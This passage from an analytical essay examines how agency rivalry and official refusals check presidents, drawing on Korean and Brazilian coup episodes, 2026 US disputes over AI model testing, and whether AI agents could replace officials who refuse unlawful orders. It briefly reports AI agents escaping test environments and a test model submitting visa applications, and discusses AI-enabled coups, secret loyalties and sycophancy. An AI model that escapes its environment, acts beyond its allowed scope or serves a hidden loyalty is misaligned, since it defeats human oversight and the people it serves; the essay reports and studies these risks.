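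Yoon also had a force of his own, the Presidential Security Service, which guards the president and answers to him. In January 2025 it formed human chains and parked vehicles across the road to keep investigators from arresting him. They arrested him two weeks later, when most of the guards stood aside. Kim (2026) reported in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that the court upheld his seven-year sentence that July, partly for using the guards against the police. The episode fits De Bruin's account of why guards resist, except that these guards were protecting a leader from lawful arrest.

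Yoon's other trials are ongoing. ABC News' *South Korean prosecutor seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026) reports that both sides appealed the life sentence he received in February for leading a rebellion. The Seoul High Court will rule on January 26, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

In a separate case, the same court cut another of Yoon's sentences from 30 years to 23 on December 4, 2026. It found that he had approved drone flights into North Korea before December 2024 to provoke a reaction that could justify martial law. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that his defence minister also got 23 years and the former head of the counterintelligence command got 10. The military's drone unit carried out the flights, and no rival agency exposed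 their purpose at the time.

### Brazil, 2022–23

Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in October 2022. In the following weeks he met the commanders of the army, navy and air force and discussed emergency measures that could have kept him in office. The army commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, and the air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior, said in testimony that came out later that they had refused to take part. Baptista also testified that the navy commander, Admiral Almir Garnier, had offered Bolsonaro his forces, which Garnier denied.

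Baptista and Freire Gomes differ on how far the army's resistance went. Baptista told the police that Freire Gomes had threatened to arrest Bolsonaro if he went ahead, but Freire Gomes said in court that he had only warned the president of the legal consequences.

Garnier's support could not replace the army's, because the army is much larger than the navy and has troops all over the country, while the navy's are mostly on the coast. An attempt to overturn the election without the army would probably have meant fighting it. In practice the president needed the army's cooperation, although no law gave its commander a veto over him.

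Bolsonaro's allies also looked for ways around the commanders. Federal police accused a group of officers, several from the army's special forces, of planning to kill Lula and a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes. The police alleged that a general working in the presidential palace had printed the plan there. Nobody carried it out, and investigators said this was partly because the army command refused to join the coup. On January 8, 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential offices. Many of them called on the military to step in, but it did not.

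There is no strong evidence that competition between the services explains any of this. Freire Gomes and Baptista belonged to rival services but took the same side, and both gave legal reasons. They also had reason to expect foreign opposition, because American officials had spent much of 2022 telling Brazil's military to respect the election result.

A panel of Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and Garnier to 24 in September 2025. Bolsonaro is the first former Brazilian president convicted of attempting a coup, according to ABC News' *Brazil Supreme Court reviews law that would reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's sentence* (2026). He is serving his sentence at home because of poor health. Congress has changed how courts calculate sentences for such crimes, and a majority of the Supreme Court voted to uphold the new law on December 6, 2026, according to The Straits Times'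 *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law* (2026). Moraes, the judge whom the plotters allegedly meant to kill, is expected to decide how much shorter Bolsonaro's sentence will be.

### Did rivalry cause the refusals?

Hoover is the only one of these officials for whom rivalry was a major reason to refuse, and even he seems to have worried more about a scandal. Comey's department was not competing with the NSA for the surveillance programme. Hong, Cho and Freire Gomes said they based their decisions on law and conscience, though officials have an obvious reason to say that in court.

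The organisations' separation mattered more than their rivalry. Comey could refuse because the NSA's director was not his boss, and Freire Gomes did not need Garnier's permission to keep the army out of the plot. A separate chain of command puts an official in a position to refuse, whether or not the official's organisation competes with the others.

Legislatures and courts also account for some of the apparent resistance by agencies. In 1970 the armed services did not want to take part in domestic spying. The Army's representative at the meetings to draft Huston's plan had been preparing for Senate hearings on the Army's surveillance of civilians, and he later told the Church Committee that the Army would have resisted much less without the hearings. The only restrictions on spying that the plan left in place were the existing limits on military undercover agents. In Seoul, Cho and Hong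 gave the lawmakers time, but the Assembly's vote ended martial law. If the Assembly had not met that night, Yoon could have replaced the reluctant officers the next morning.

The threat of prosecution deters officials from obeying illegal orders only if they expect courts to punish them. South Korean officers had some reason to expect this. In 1996 a court convicted two former presidents, Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo, of seizing power as generals, though both received pardons a year later. The American precedent is weaker. Courts overturned the convictions of North and Poindexter on appeal, and in December 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other Iran-Contra defendants, including Weinberger, whose trial had not begun. A president who can pardon officials before their trials can remove much of the legal risk of following his orders.

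### Refusals are easier to find than compliance

Lists of cases like these probably make refusal look more common than it is. An official who refuses may resign, testify or write a memoir, but one who obeys an unlawful order has good reason to keep quiet. Suppose presidents give 100 unlawful orders and officials refuse 10 of them. If the public eventually learns of 8 of the refusals but only 9 of the 90 orders that officials obeyed, officials will seem to refuse almost half the time instead of a tenth of the time.

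The CIA opened mail for about two decades, and no rival agency stopped it. The FBI knew about the programme and submitted names to it, and this compliance came to light only because Congress investigated. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) found that officials often did not consider the legal questions that intelligence programmes raised. William Sullivan, the FBI official who had led the drafting of the 1970 report, testified that in ten years on the government's main intelligence board he never heard anybody, himself included, ask whether a proposed action was lawful. Huston could not remember anyone in the working group objecting to the illegal options. The surveillance dispute also seems a less clear example of a check, because the programme began in October 2001 and ran for more than two years before Comey refused to certify it.

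Some refusals also stay hidden, usually because they work. Mitchell told the Church Committee that before July 1970 he had turned down individual items from the Huston Plan that people brought to him. Those refusals became known outside the administration only because the larger plan failed and a Senate committee asked him about it five years later.

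## Who decided the 2026 disputes between agencies over AI?

Donald Trump or his staff settled most of the 2026 disputes between federal agencies over AI. A judge suspended one of his orders, but there is no public evidence that an agency stopped him from doing something he wanted. The evidence is patchy, because many of the details come from officials and industry figures who spoke to reporters anonymously and had a side to defend.

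### Who should test frontier models?

The dispute over testing began in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic revealed how good its Mythos model was at finding software flaws. Mythos found more than 10,000 previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Officials began to discuss testing new models before release, then argued about which part of the government should do it.

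CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, already had voluntary agreements with some developers. The Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials objected that companies would be less willing to cooperate with intelligence agencies, and that other countries would no longer see the tests as safety tests. National security officials thought intelligence agencies should examine any model that could break into computers by itself before it was released to the public. They had some support in Congress. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the agencies not to have early access, as Görgen recounts in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026).

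The dispute extended beyond the two departments. The cyber director works in the White House, so some of the president's own staff were on the intelligence agencies' side.

The best-known description of the dispute comes from *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, in which Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku quoted one person calling it a "knife fight". They attributed their account of the split to two people who spoke anonymously because the proposal was still secret.

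CAISI announced its agreements with three more developers on May 5, and within days the announcement had disappeared from its website. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* cites a single unnamed source, who said CAISI's staff were told to take the page down without explanation. The White House and the Commerce Department would not explain the removal on the record either. Nobody has established who gave the instruction, though the removal looks like a defeat for Commerce. CAISI kept operating, and later that month it was reportedly forming a task force with other agencies to run classified evaluations.

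A third group opposed anything that resembled government approval of models. In early May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on television that future models might go through a process like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI czar until March, played this down. Sacks argued that the real danger came from Chinese models, which might have similar hacking abilities within six months, and that the government should use that time to strengthen its own systems. Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

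### The order that Trump cancelled on May 21

By the third week of May, officials had drafted a compromise. On May 20 the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before its scheduled start, when some guests were already on flights, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

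Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had each spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Washington Post reporting that Görgen cites. One official said that Sacks made his call "unbeknownst to anybody" and that it "derailed" the order. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice and slow American companies down. Much less is public about what Musk and Zuckerberg told the president. Both run companies that develop AI models, and Görgen thinks Musk's company stood to gain from the order's collapse.

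Trump explained to reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to endanger the country's lead over China. An unnamed source said that he "just hates regulation". The calls may have changed his mind, or just given him a reason to do what he already preferred.

None of the three callers ran an agency. Sacks still co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers, but it has no authority over departments. Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were among the officials who had negotiated the draft. Roosevelt heard from both Ickes and Hopkins, but if Sacks's call really surprised everybody, these officials had little chance to answer him before Trump decided.

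The draft required little of AI companies. It directed government agencies to improve their own cyber defences and hire more specialists, and it put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws. Developers could choose to give the government early access to their most capable models, and the text ruled out any compulsory licence. It directed the attorney general to prosecute people who used AI to break into computers. The Next Web describes a stronger draft, with reporting requirements for companies and a formal mandate for CAISI. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote the leaked text, so their version is probably more reliable.

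There were reasonable objections even to this draft. A developer that gave the government 90 days with a model would release it later than a competitor that refused. One critic noted that companies had recently released six models in three months, and CAISI might not have had the staff to keep up. The draft also let officials help choose the "trusted partners" who would get models early, which could favour some companies over others. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the security benefits outweighed these drawbacks. Some of Trump's supporters wanted him to go much further. Days before the planned ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had urged him to make testing mandatory.

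Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, only 12 days after he had cancelled the first.

| Subject | May draft | June 2 order |
|---|---|---|
| Early government access | 90 days before public release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Classified benchmark of hacking ability | NSA leads | Treasury, NSA and the cyber agency CISA lead together |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | Treasury |
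| Commerce's role | Advice through NIST, its standards agency | Advice through NIST |
| Compulsory licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out |

AI companies gained the most from the changes, because the government's early-access period fell by at least two-thirds. They might still wait longer than 30 days to release a model to the public, because the trusted partners would get it first. The NSA now had to share work on the benchmark with the Treasury, but the June order let the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order did not include the proposed intelligence centre. Commerce had kept the tests from moving there, but its formal role was only advisory.

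In practice, the Commerce Department may have recovered much of the work that the June order seemed to take away. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, also citing unnamed sources, that the department was managing the voluntary reviews and had already used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The reviews had also expanded in August, when officials told developers that they would check whether new models could help make biological weapons or break into the networks that control nuclear weapons.

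Departments therefore had some influence over the result. Bessent, Wiles and Cairncross got Trump to sign a text close to the one he had rejected, probably because they could keep raising it after Sacks had made his call. But they had to persuade Trump, because none of them could have issued a presidential order if he had refused again in June.

### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

The dispute over Anthropic began earlier, in February 2026, over a contract. Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to promise not to use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of American citizens. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI. He declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might use to spy on or sabotage military systems. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's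 products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended Trump's order and one of the two designations. She thought the government had probably punished the company illegally for expressing its views. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. Most agencies could therefore go on using Claude, but the Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of its own contracts. In June, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the White House had said little since its defeat in court, while agencies clamoured for the new model. The litigation was still going on when Klare wrote about it in September.

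The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the ban should have applied to it, but by April it was using Mythos. Its senior officials argued that without the model it would be far harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The NSA was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government called giving up Mythos "unilateral disarmament".

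Other parts of the Pentagon kept enforcing the ban. In mid-July the Air Force wrote to many of the largest military contractors, telling them to remove Anthropic's products from all software for weapons and control systems by September 1. The deadline was close to the end of the six months Trump had allowed in February, and contractors who missed it would risk all their business with the Pentagon. Less than a month after the letters went out, contractors heard that they could ignore the instruction for now.

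No public evidence shows that the NSA was responsible for this reversal. The contractors may have complained that they could not meet the deadline, or Pentagon lawyers may have worried about the litigation. The Air Force postponed the purge without giving it up.

The NSA made the Pentagon's ban less complete by keeping Mythos, which its own department had banned. It did so because it could point to work that would suffer without it. For a few months, Mythos may have met a need that no other company's product could. Pentagon officials denied that the ban had left the military behind, and one said the department had adopted a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Gemini might help a commander who wanted a chatbot, but the NSA was using Mythos to find unknown flaws in software.

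The NSA's actions look less like a check on presidential control when we consider who could have allowed them. Hegseth has authority over the agency and could have ordered it to stop. If he approved an exception, nobody overruled him. If the White House told him to approve it, the president's staff restrained the Pentagon, and the NSA only argued for the exception. The reporting shows that the NSA had permission but doesn't identify who gave it.

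The NSA did not check the president. When its use of Mythos became public in April, Lin had already suspended Trump's order, and Trump's chief of staff was meeting Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. The NSA also wanted the model so it could do more for the government, including breaking into foreign computers. An agency that insists on keeping a powerful tool gives the president more power, even if it annoys the defense secretary.

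Anthropic's original demand, which tried to rule out mass surveillance of Americans, is much closer to the invented case of the protest search. The demand came from the company rather than an agency, and nothing public suggests that the NSA supported it, only that the NSA wanted access to Anthropic's model. Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, bans the use of AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against citizens. But if the attorney general declared the protest search lawful, the ban would not stop it, and a supplier that kept refusing to allow it could lose its contracts under the same memorandum.

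### The Super Intelligence Force

In September Trump said he wanted an "AI Force" and a new AI czar. Gold reported in *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* (2026) that Bessent became the favourite for czar until Trump ruled him out and said Bessent didn't want the job. On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

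The Force has three vice chairs, according to Riley's *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (2026): Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees civil service rules. Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth and Bessent are also members. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Sacks advise from outside the government, although Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) lists Sacks as part of the group.

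The Force reports to Trump and Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Under its charter, it must plan for AI-enabled threats to society "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to recommend how agencies could respond better with their existing powers. It has no budget and no authority from Congress, as Stan points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

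Press reports name no members from the Energy or Commerce Department, although there doesn't seem to be a complete public list. The Pentagon has both Hegseth and Michael. If Commerce has no seat, the officials who know most about the voluntary model reviews would have to rely on Clayton or Bessent to defend the reviews.

Ferguson's role shows how the White House can draw an agency that Congress designed to be independent into its own operations. He had recently opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that escaped from their test environments. He now also helps lead a group that reports to Wiles and is supposed to work with two of the organisations he is investigating. Since *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, Trump has been able to dismiss him at will. There is no evidence that the White House has tried to steer the investigation,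 but doing so would now be easier.

The members disagree about AI. According to Curi, Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some government oversight behind the scenes, while Michael and Sacks worry that new rules would slow development or protect the biggest companies from competition. Kupor told Curi in an interview that such differences were normal in Washington and that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win. He suggested dividing AI regulation among several agencies as one possible recommendation. That would create more rival agencies, but Trump would have approved the limits of each agency's authority.

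The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, counted the 120 days from that meeting, so they would end in mid-February 2027. The Force commissioned a study from the president's science and technology advisers on threats to computer systems and infrastructure, biological risks, and control of the models. Sacks is to lead the study, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). Five months earlier, he had helped to block an order on testing frontier models.

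The vice chairs each lead a committee, Kupor's on critical infrastructure and Ferguson's on law enforcement. Michael is to develop a system for AI laboratories to warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other problems. If the warnings go first to Michael, other agencies and Congress may depend on a Pentagon official to tell them about a dangerous failure. The White House has not explained who else would receive the warnings.

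The Force can put pressure on companies, but it needs other agencies to punish them. That week its leaders publicly warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Participants in the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Stan in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Clayton told CNBC that any enforcement would come from the FTC or the Justice Department.

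Clayton also co-leads, with Cairncross, a group that oversees the voluntary safety accord six companies signed with Trump in September. On December 3 the task force's leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies have until the end of December to hire outside safety auditors. This is progress, since the accord originally had no timetable, but the accord is still not binding.

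### Did infighting paralyse policy or strengthen Trump?

The Next Web argued in May that the three-way fight had paralysed federal AI policy. The country still had no framework for testing models, weeks after Mythos had shown why it might need one. Companies did not know what the government expected, and officials got access to models through private arrangements. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called these arrangements "opaque and essentially lawless", according to Frazier and Rozenshtein.

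Trump signed the revised order only 12 days after cancelling the first. Some of the earlier delay had little to do with rivalry between agencies. An industry source told Axios that the administration might wait for the outcome of Trump's mid-May summit in Beijing before making decisions about AI. The new order left some agencies' roles unsettled, and officials were still working them out in August.

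The evidence suggests that delay was not even a weak check on Trump, because the officials had agreed on a text and he stopped it. Delay would count as a weak check if he had wanted a testing system and quarrelling agencies had kept him from getting one. His administration could also use its power over companies without settled rules, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June. The infighting made policy less predictable for companies but did not reduce the president's power.

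The view of Trump as arbiter explains more of what happened. He decided whether to sign the order, who would lead the Force and whom its leader would report to. But an arbiter can decide badly if he hears from only one side. Frazier and Rozenshtein complain that AI policy depended on "whomever the president happened to talk to last", and they want Congress to provide stability. On May 21 that dependence gave Sacks more influence than the treasury secretary. In that sense, control spread beyond Trump to people he was willing to listen to, but he could stop listening to them at any time.

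The proposed intelligence centre is the closest example of an agency blocking a plan. Commerce fought the centre, and the June order did not include it. But there is no evidence that Trump wanted the centre, or that he left it out because Commerce objected.

| Dispute | Main parties | Outcome | Who settled it? | Did an agency block something Trump wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests frontier models, from May | Commerce against the national cyber director and intelligence officials | No intelligence centre; the NSA labels models and Commerce reportedly manages reviews | Trump, through the June order, and then the officials who carried it out | No evidence that he wanted the centre |
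| Early access to models, May–June | Bessent, Wiles and Cairncross against Sacks and some company heads | Trump cancelled one order and signed another with a shorter access period | Trump | No; he blocked a text his officials had agreed on |
| Government-wide ban on Anthropic, from February | Trump and Hegseth against Anthropic | Suspended for most agencies; still in court in September | A federal judge, provisionally | No; the company won the suspension in court |
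| NSA's use of Mythos, from April | NSA against supporters of the Pentagon's ban | The NSA kept the model | Not publicly known | Probably not; his staff were already talking to Anthropic |
| Air Force deadline for contractors, July–August | The Air Force and its contractors | Postponed | Not publicly known | No evidence of it |
| Leadership of AI policy, September–October | Supporters and opponents of more oversight | Clayton chairs a group that includes both | Trump | No |

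## Could AI let a president do without the agencies' cooperation?

Donald Trump settled most of the AI disputes that reached him in 2026, but most government decisions never reach a president. *The Diffuse Executive* (Bernstein and Rodríguez 2023) cites a count of almost 2.1 million executive branch employees in 2014. A president who gave each of them one minute, working 12 hours a day with no days off, would need eight years, or two full terms. Presidents therefore rely on people they never meet to carry out their policies, and often to work out what those policies are.

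Law professors Bernstein and Rodríguez interviewed 39 current and former officials from 11 agencies. The officials usually understood the president's general values, but they rarely knew his view on a specific question and assumed he often didn't have one. Political appointees pursued their own projects, and career staff also started changes, for example when a regulation no longer fitted what they saw in the field. A typical decision involved dozens of people. The main exception was the rulemaking for Barack Obama's health care law, which White House staff supervised closely. Even then, they mostly set the schedule and questioned whether each choice would survive a lawsuit.

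These officials handled matters such as benefits, industry regulation and law enforcement. A secret AI project would involve fewer people and get more of the president's attention, but it would still produce many small decisions he never saw. In the hypothetical protest search, someone other than the president would have to decide what counts as a protest and who counts as an organiser.

Bernstein and Rodríguez think spreading decisions out this way makes government more responsive to the people it affects. They also consider a truly unitary executive impossible in a country this large.

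### A model of the president's preferences

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, agreed that no president had ever had that much control. But in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), he argued that AI could make it possible and described five ways it could concentrate power in the White House.

AI could let a president do more in four ways. Attacks using AI could create a near-permanent emergency, and courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies. Automated surveillance could let agencies enforce every law against everyone, whereas prosecutors today have to choose their cases. The government could flood public debate with messages tailored to each citizen, because the First Amendment doesn't restrict the government's own speech. In national security, official secrecy could hide AI systems whose decisions even their operators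 can't explain, a combination that the law professor Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box".

Rozenshtein's fifth mechanism would give the president more control over the officials who use these powers. Agencies would use a model trained on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts to check their memos, agendas and recommendations against his predicted wishes. Rozenshtein estimates that even a president who loves policy has time for only 20 or 30 big issues. If the president had never thought about a rule on wetlands permits, the model could infer a position from his energy policy. White House staff would occasionally show him a sample of the model's answers and correct the model where he disagreed.

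*Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a presidential AI "oracle" that officials would have to consult before putting any policy into effect. Software could also score routine cases such as asylum applications, and the White House could decide how generous or harsh the scoring should be.

Rozenshtein's main evidence that this has begun is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group Trump set up in 2025. In the lecture, he said DOGE had used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, to classify federal employees' replies to a mass email. Some weeks later, he told Goldsmith he didn't know how far DOGE had got. The episode shows that people close to the president wanted this kind of control, but not that they achieved it.

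Rozenshtein has since joined Anthropic as a member of technical staff, on leave from the University of Minnesota. He is also an affiliate of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, according to its page *Prof Alan Z. Rozenshtein*. Anthropic has a stake in arguments about limits on government AI because of its dispute with the Pentagon.

### Whose preferences would the model follow?

Goldsmith doubted that a model could reliably predict what a president wants. His example was the American military's second strike on a boat during its campaign off Venezuela in September 2025. Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted it. Rozenshtein thought Trump would have ordered it, as long as he didn't expect bad publicity. If an expert on the presidency and the president himself disagree about what the president wanted, a model trained on the same public record could easily get it wrong too.

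The president may also have no preference for the model to predict. Bernstein and Rodríguez found that presidents' priorities often took shape while officials were working on a policy. On the wetlands rule, the model's answer would partly reflect the choices of whoever selected its training material and wrote its instructions, probably White House staff. Cabinet secretaries who now compete for the president's attention might compete over the model's training instead. The aide who picked which answers the president reviewed would have much the same advantage Dean Ball had when he was drafting the AI Action Plan.

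Rozenshtein replied that the model only has to represent the president better than the officials it supervises do. He accepted that it would add least in prominent decisions, where aides already know what the president wants, and most in remote parts of the bureaucracy. He thought even a 10 percent more powerful presidency would matter. This more modest claim is easier to believe. It suggests that the model would have little effect on which company was chosen to build a national AI project, but could matter a lot if an NSA lawyer were quietly delaying a request for records, because the White House would find out sooner.

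Goldsmith also pointed out that officials who argue with one another bring up facts the president didn't know. A sensible president might therefore train some models on the views of a trusted defense secretary or a lower-ranking expert. Rozenshtein agreed that there could be several oracles, but thought they would still strengthen the president's control.

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, a reply to Rozenshtein's lecture, DiNapoli (2026) expects the bigger change to come from information travelling up to the president. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, imagines a single model in the Oval Office that draws on separate AI agents, perhaps one each for State, Defense and the Treasury. Each agent would work from classified and unclassified data. After hearing from his advisers, a president in a crisis could ask the model to compare his options.

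An AI model with access to the agencies' files would make it harder for one agency to control what the president reads. With files from the CIA and the Energy Department, it could have shown George W. Bush their rival explanations of Iraq's aluminium tubes side by side. Roosevelt had to wait for Ickes and Hopkins to complain about each other, but a president with this model could look for disagreements himself. Congress and the public would learn nothing from it. The president might not learn much either if the model tended to agree with its user, which AI researchers call sycophancy. DiNapoli warns that this could create an echo chamber at the top of the government.

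### Replacing the people who might refuse

The systems that Rozenshtein and DiNapoli describe would help a president supervise and question his officials. AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, could also do some of the officials' work, and the president would then need fewer people to agree.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar made the best-known version of this argument in Forethought's 2025 study of AI-enabled coups. They point out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through a society. Sufficiently advanced AI could do these people's jobs while staying loyal to one person. They name heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to use AI to seize power, even in established democracies. They also warn that builders could give AI systems secret loyalties.

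The study is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development, so part of its argument depends on further progress. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone plans a coup. Governments can't antagonise their soldiers and police too much, who could overthrow them or stand aside while someone else did. A government that automates its security forces has less reason to worry about this.

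*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists reasons human officials may refuse to break the law, which AI systems lack by default. The law protects officials who refuse, a later administration might prosecute those who don't, and many officials have moral or political commitments of their own. They can also leak secrets, which government AI systems will be designed to keep, so officials may prefer to use AI for their most controversial work.

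The size of the workforce affects the chance of a leak. Rozenshtein said in his lecture that 20 people using the Pentagon's Maven system can do work that once took 2,000. Suppose each person who works on an unlawful programme has a one in a thousand chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is then about 86 percent with 2,000 people and 2 percent with 20. The real figure for 20 could be lower still, because a president can choose 20 loyal people much more easily than 2,000. But each of the 20 would probably know more about the whole programme.

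AI could also remove the protection that career staff provide. In the earlier example of four agencies, needing the staff to cooperate cut an order's chance of going ahead from 59 to 24 percent. If AI did the staff's work, the chance would return to 59 percent.

Presidents have turned to their own staff when agencies were unwilling or unable to act, as when Nixon's Plumbers investigated leaks and Reagan's National Security Council staff supported the Contras. The small size of these staffs limited how much they could do. If 30 White House aides could direct thousands of AI agents, they might do analysis that once needed a whole department.

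### What AI agents could do by late 2026

Some of the best recent evidence comes from AI companies' own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much work the company's researchers were delegating to coding agents. Agents completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, so the agents may have improved by less than these figures suggest.

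The AI agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded in 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed in 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running trained models. OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' research judgement.

These figures will probably soon be out of date. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, though Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate. In his 2025 lecture, Rozenshtein expected AI to produce advanced mathematical proofs by 2030. In October 2026, OpenAI published proofs by an internal model.

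With AI agents that succeed at 46 percent of tasks, a government office would still need people, but fewer of them. Suppose an office has 40 analysts, agents complete 46 percent of its work, and checking a completed task takes a quarter of the time a person would need to do it. The office then needs about 26 analysts. At a 90 percent success rate it would need 13, most of whom would be checking the agents' work. These checkers could still refuse or report an unlawful order. But a president who mainly wanted to frighten protesters might not care if the list contained mistakes, and could do without many of the checkers.

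Government offices are also harder to automate than AI laboratories. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agencies to keep adopting software more slowly than companies do. Goldsmith was very sceptical that the government could build Rozenshtein's oracle within three to five years, and Rozenshtein agreed that it couldn't do so across the whole government. But the Pentagon's secret work may not lag as far behind. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 mentions May 2026 agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks.

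Some work still needs a person, however good the software is. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that courts would probably insist on a human to represent the United States. According to DiNapoli, Justice Department opinions hold that only the president can decide whether to approve a bill, and it is unclear whether an AI agent could hold a cabinet secretary's powers. Under the White House's June memorandum, agency heads who grant a company an exception must personally report it in writing. But a rule like this only guarantees that somebody has to sign, and in 2004 the White House counsel signed when the Justice Department would not.

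| What an order might need | Could AI supply it in late 2026? | Who could still refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis, drafting and coding | Much of it, with people checking | The remaining staff, and perhaps the AI's supplier |
| A signature required by law | No | The official concerned, until the president finds a replacement |
| Secret records and encryption keys | No, though AI could process records after an agency delivers them | The agency that holds them |
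| Arrests and control of buildings | Mostly not | Soldiers, police and guards |
| Knowledge that nobody has written down | No | The people who have it |

The unwritten knowledge of agency staff is easy to overlook. Career staff told Bernstein and Rodríguez how they noticed mismatches between the rules and conditions on the ground, which an AI agent reading only the rules would miss. In a self-coup, force matters even more than this knowledge. President Yoon needed soldiers at the National Assembly in Seoul, and an AI agent confined to a computer could not have stopped the lawmakers who climbed the fences. Autonomous weapons would let AI use physical force, which is why Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about the military.

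For now, AI mainly threatens checks that depend on the president needing many people's labour. It is much less of a threat to the power of an agency that holds something the president needs. If the NSA refused to hand over its records for the protest search, a thousand AI agents in the White House would have nothing to search. But once another agency had a copy, the AI agents could do the work of the analysts who might have objected.

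### Would agencies that share a model still disagree?

Agencies often disagree because they have different missions and budgets, and using the same AI model wouldn't change that. For example, a Navy officer could ask a model for the best case for submarines, and an Air Force officer could ask it for the best case for bombers. Both would get useful memos, and the two services would keep competing for money.

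Agencies that share a model might become worse at catching each other's mistakes. If three agencies used different models that each misjudged a certain kind of threat 20 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, all three would be wrong together 0.8 percent of the time. If they gave one such model the same evidence and accepted its answer, they could all be wrong 20 percent of the time. The actual rate would probably be somewhere in between, since agencies have their own data and experts. If the CIA and the Energy Department had both relied on one model that wrongly identified Iraq's tubes as centrifuge parts, the department's specialists might still have objected, but their managers would have had another reason to ignore them.

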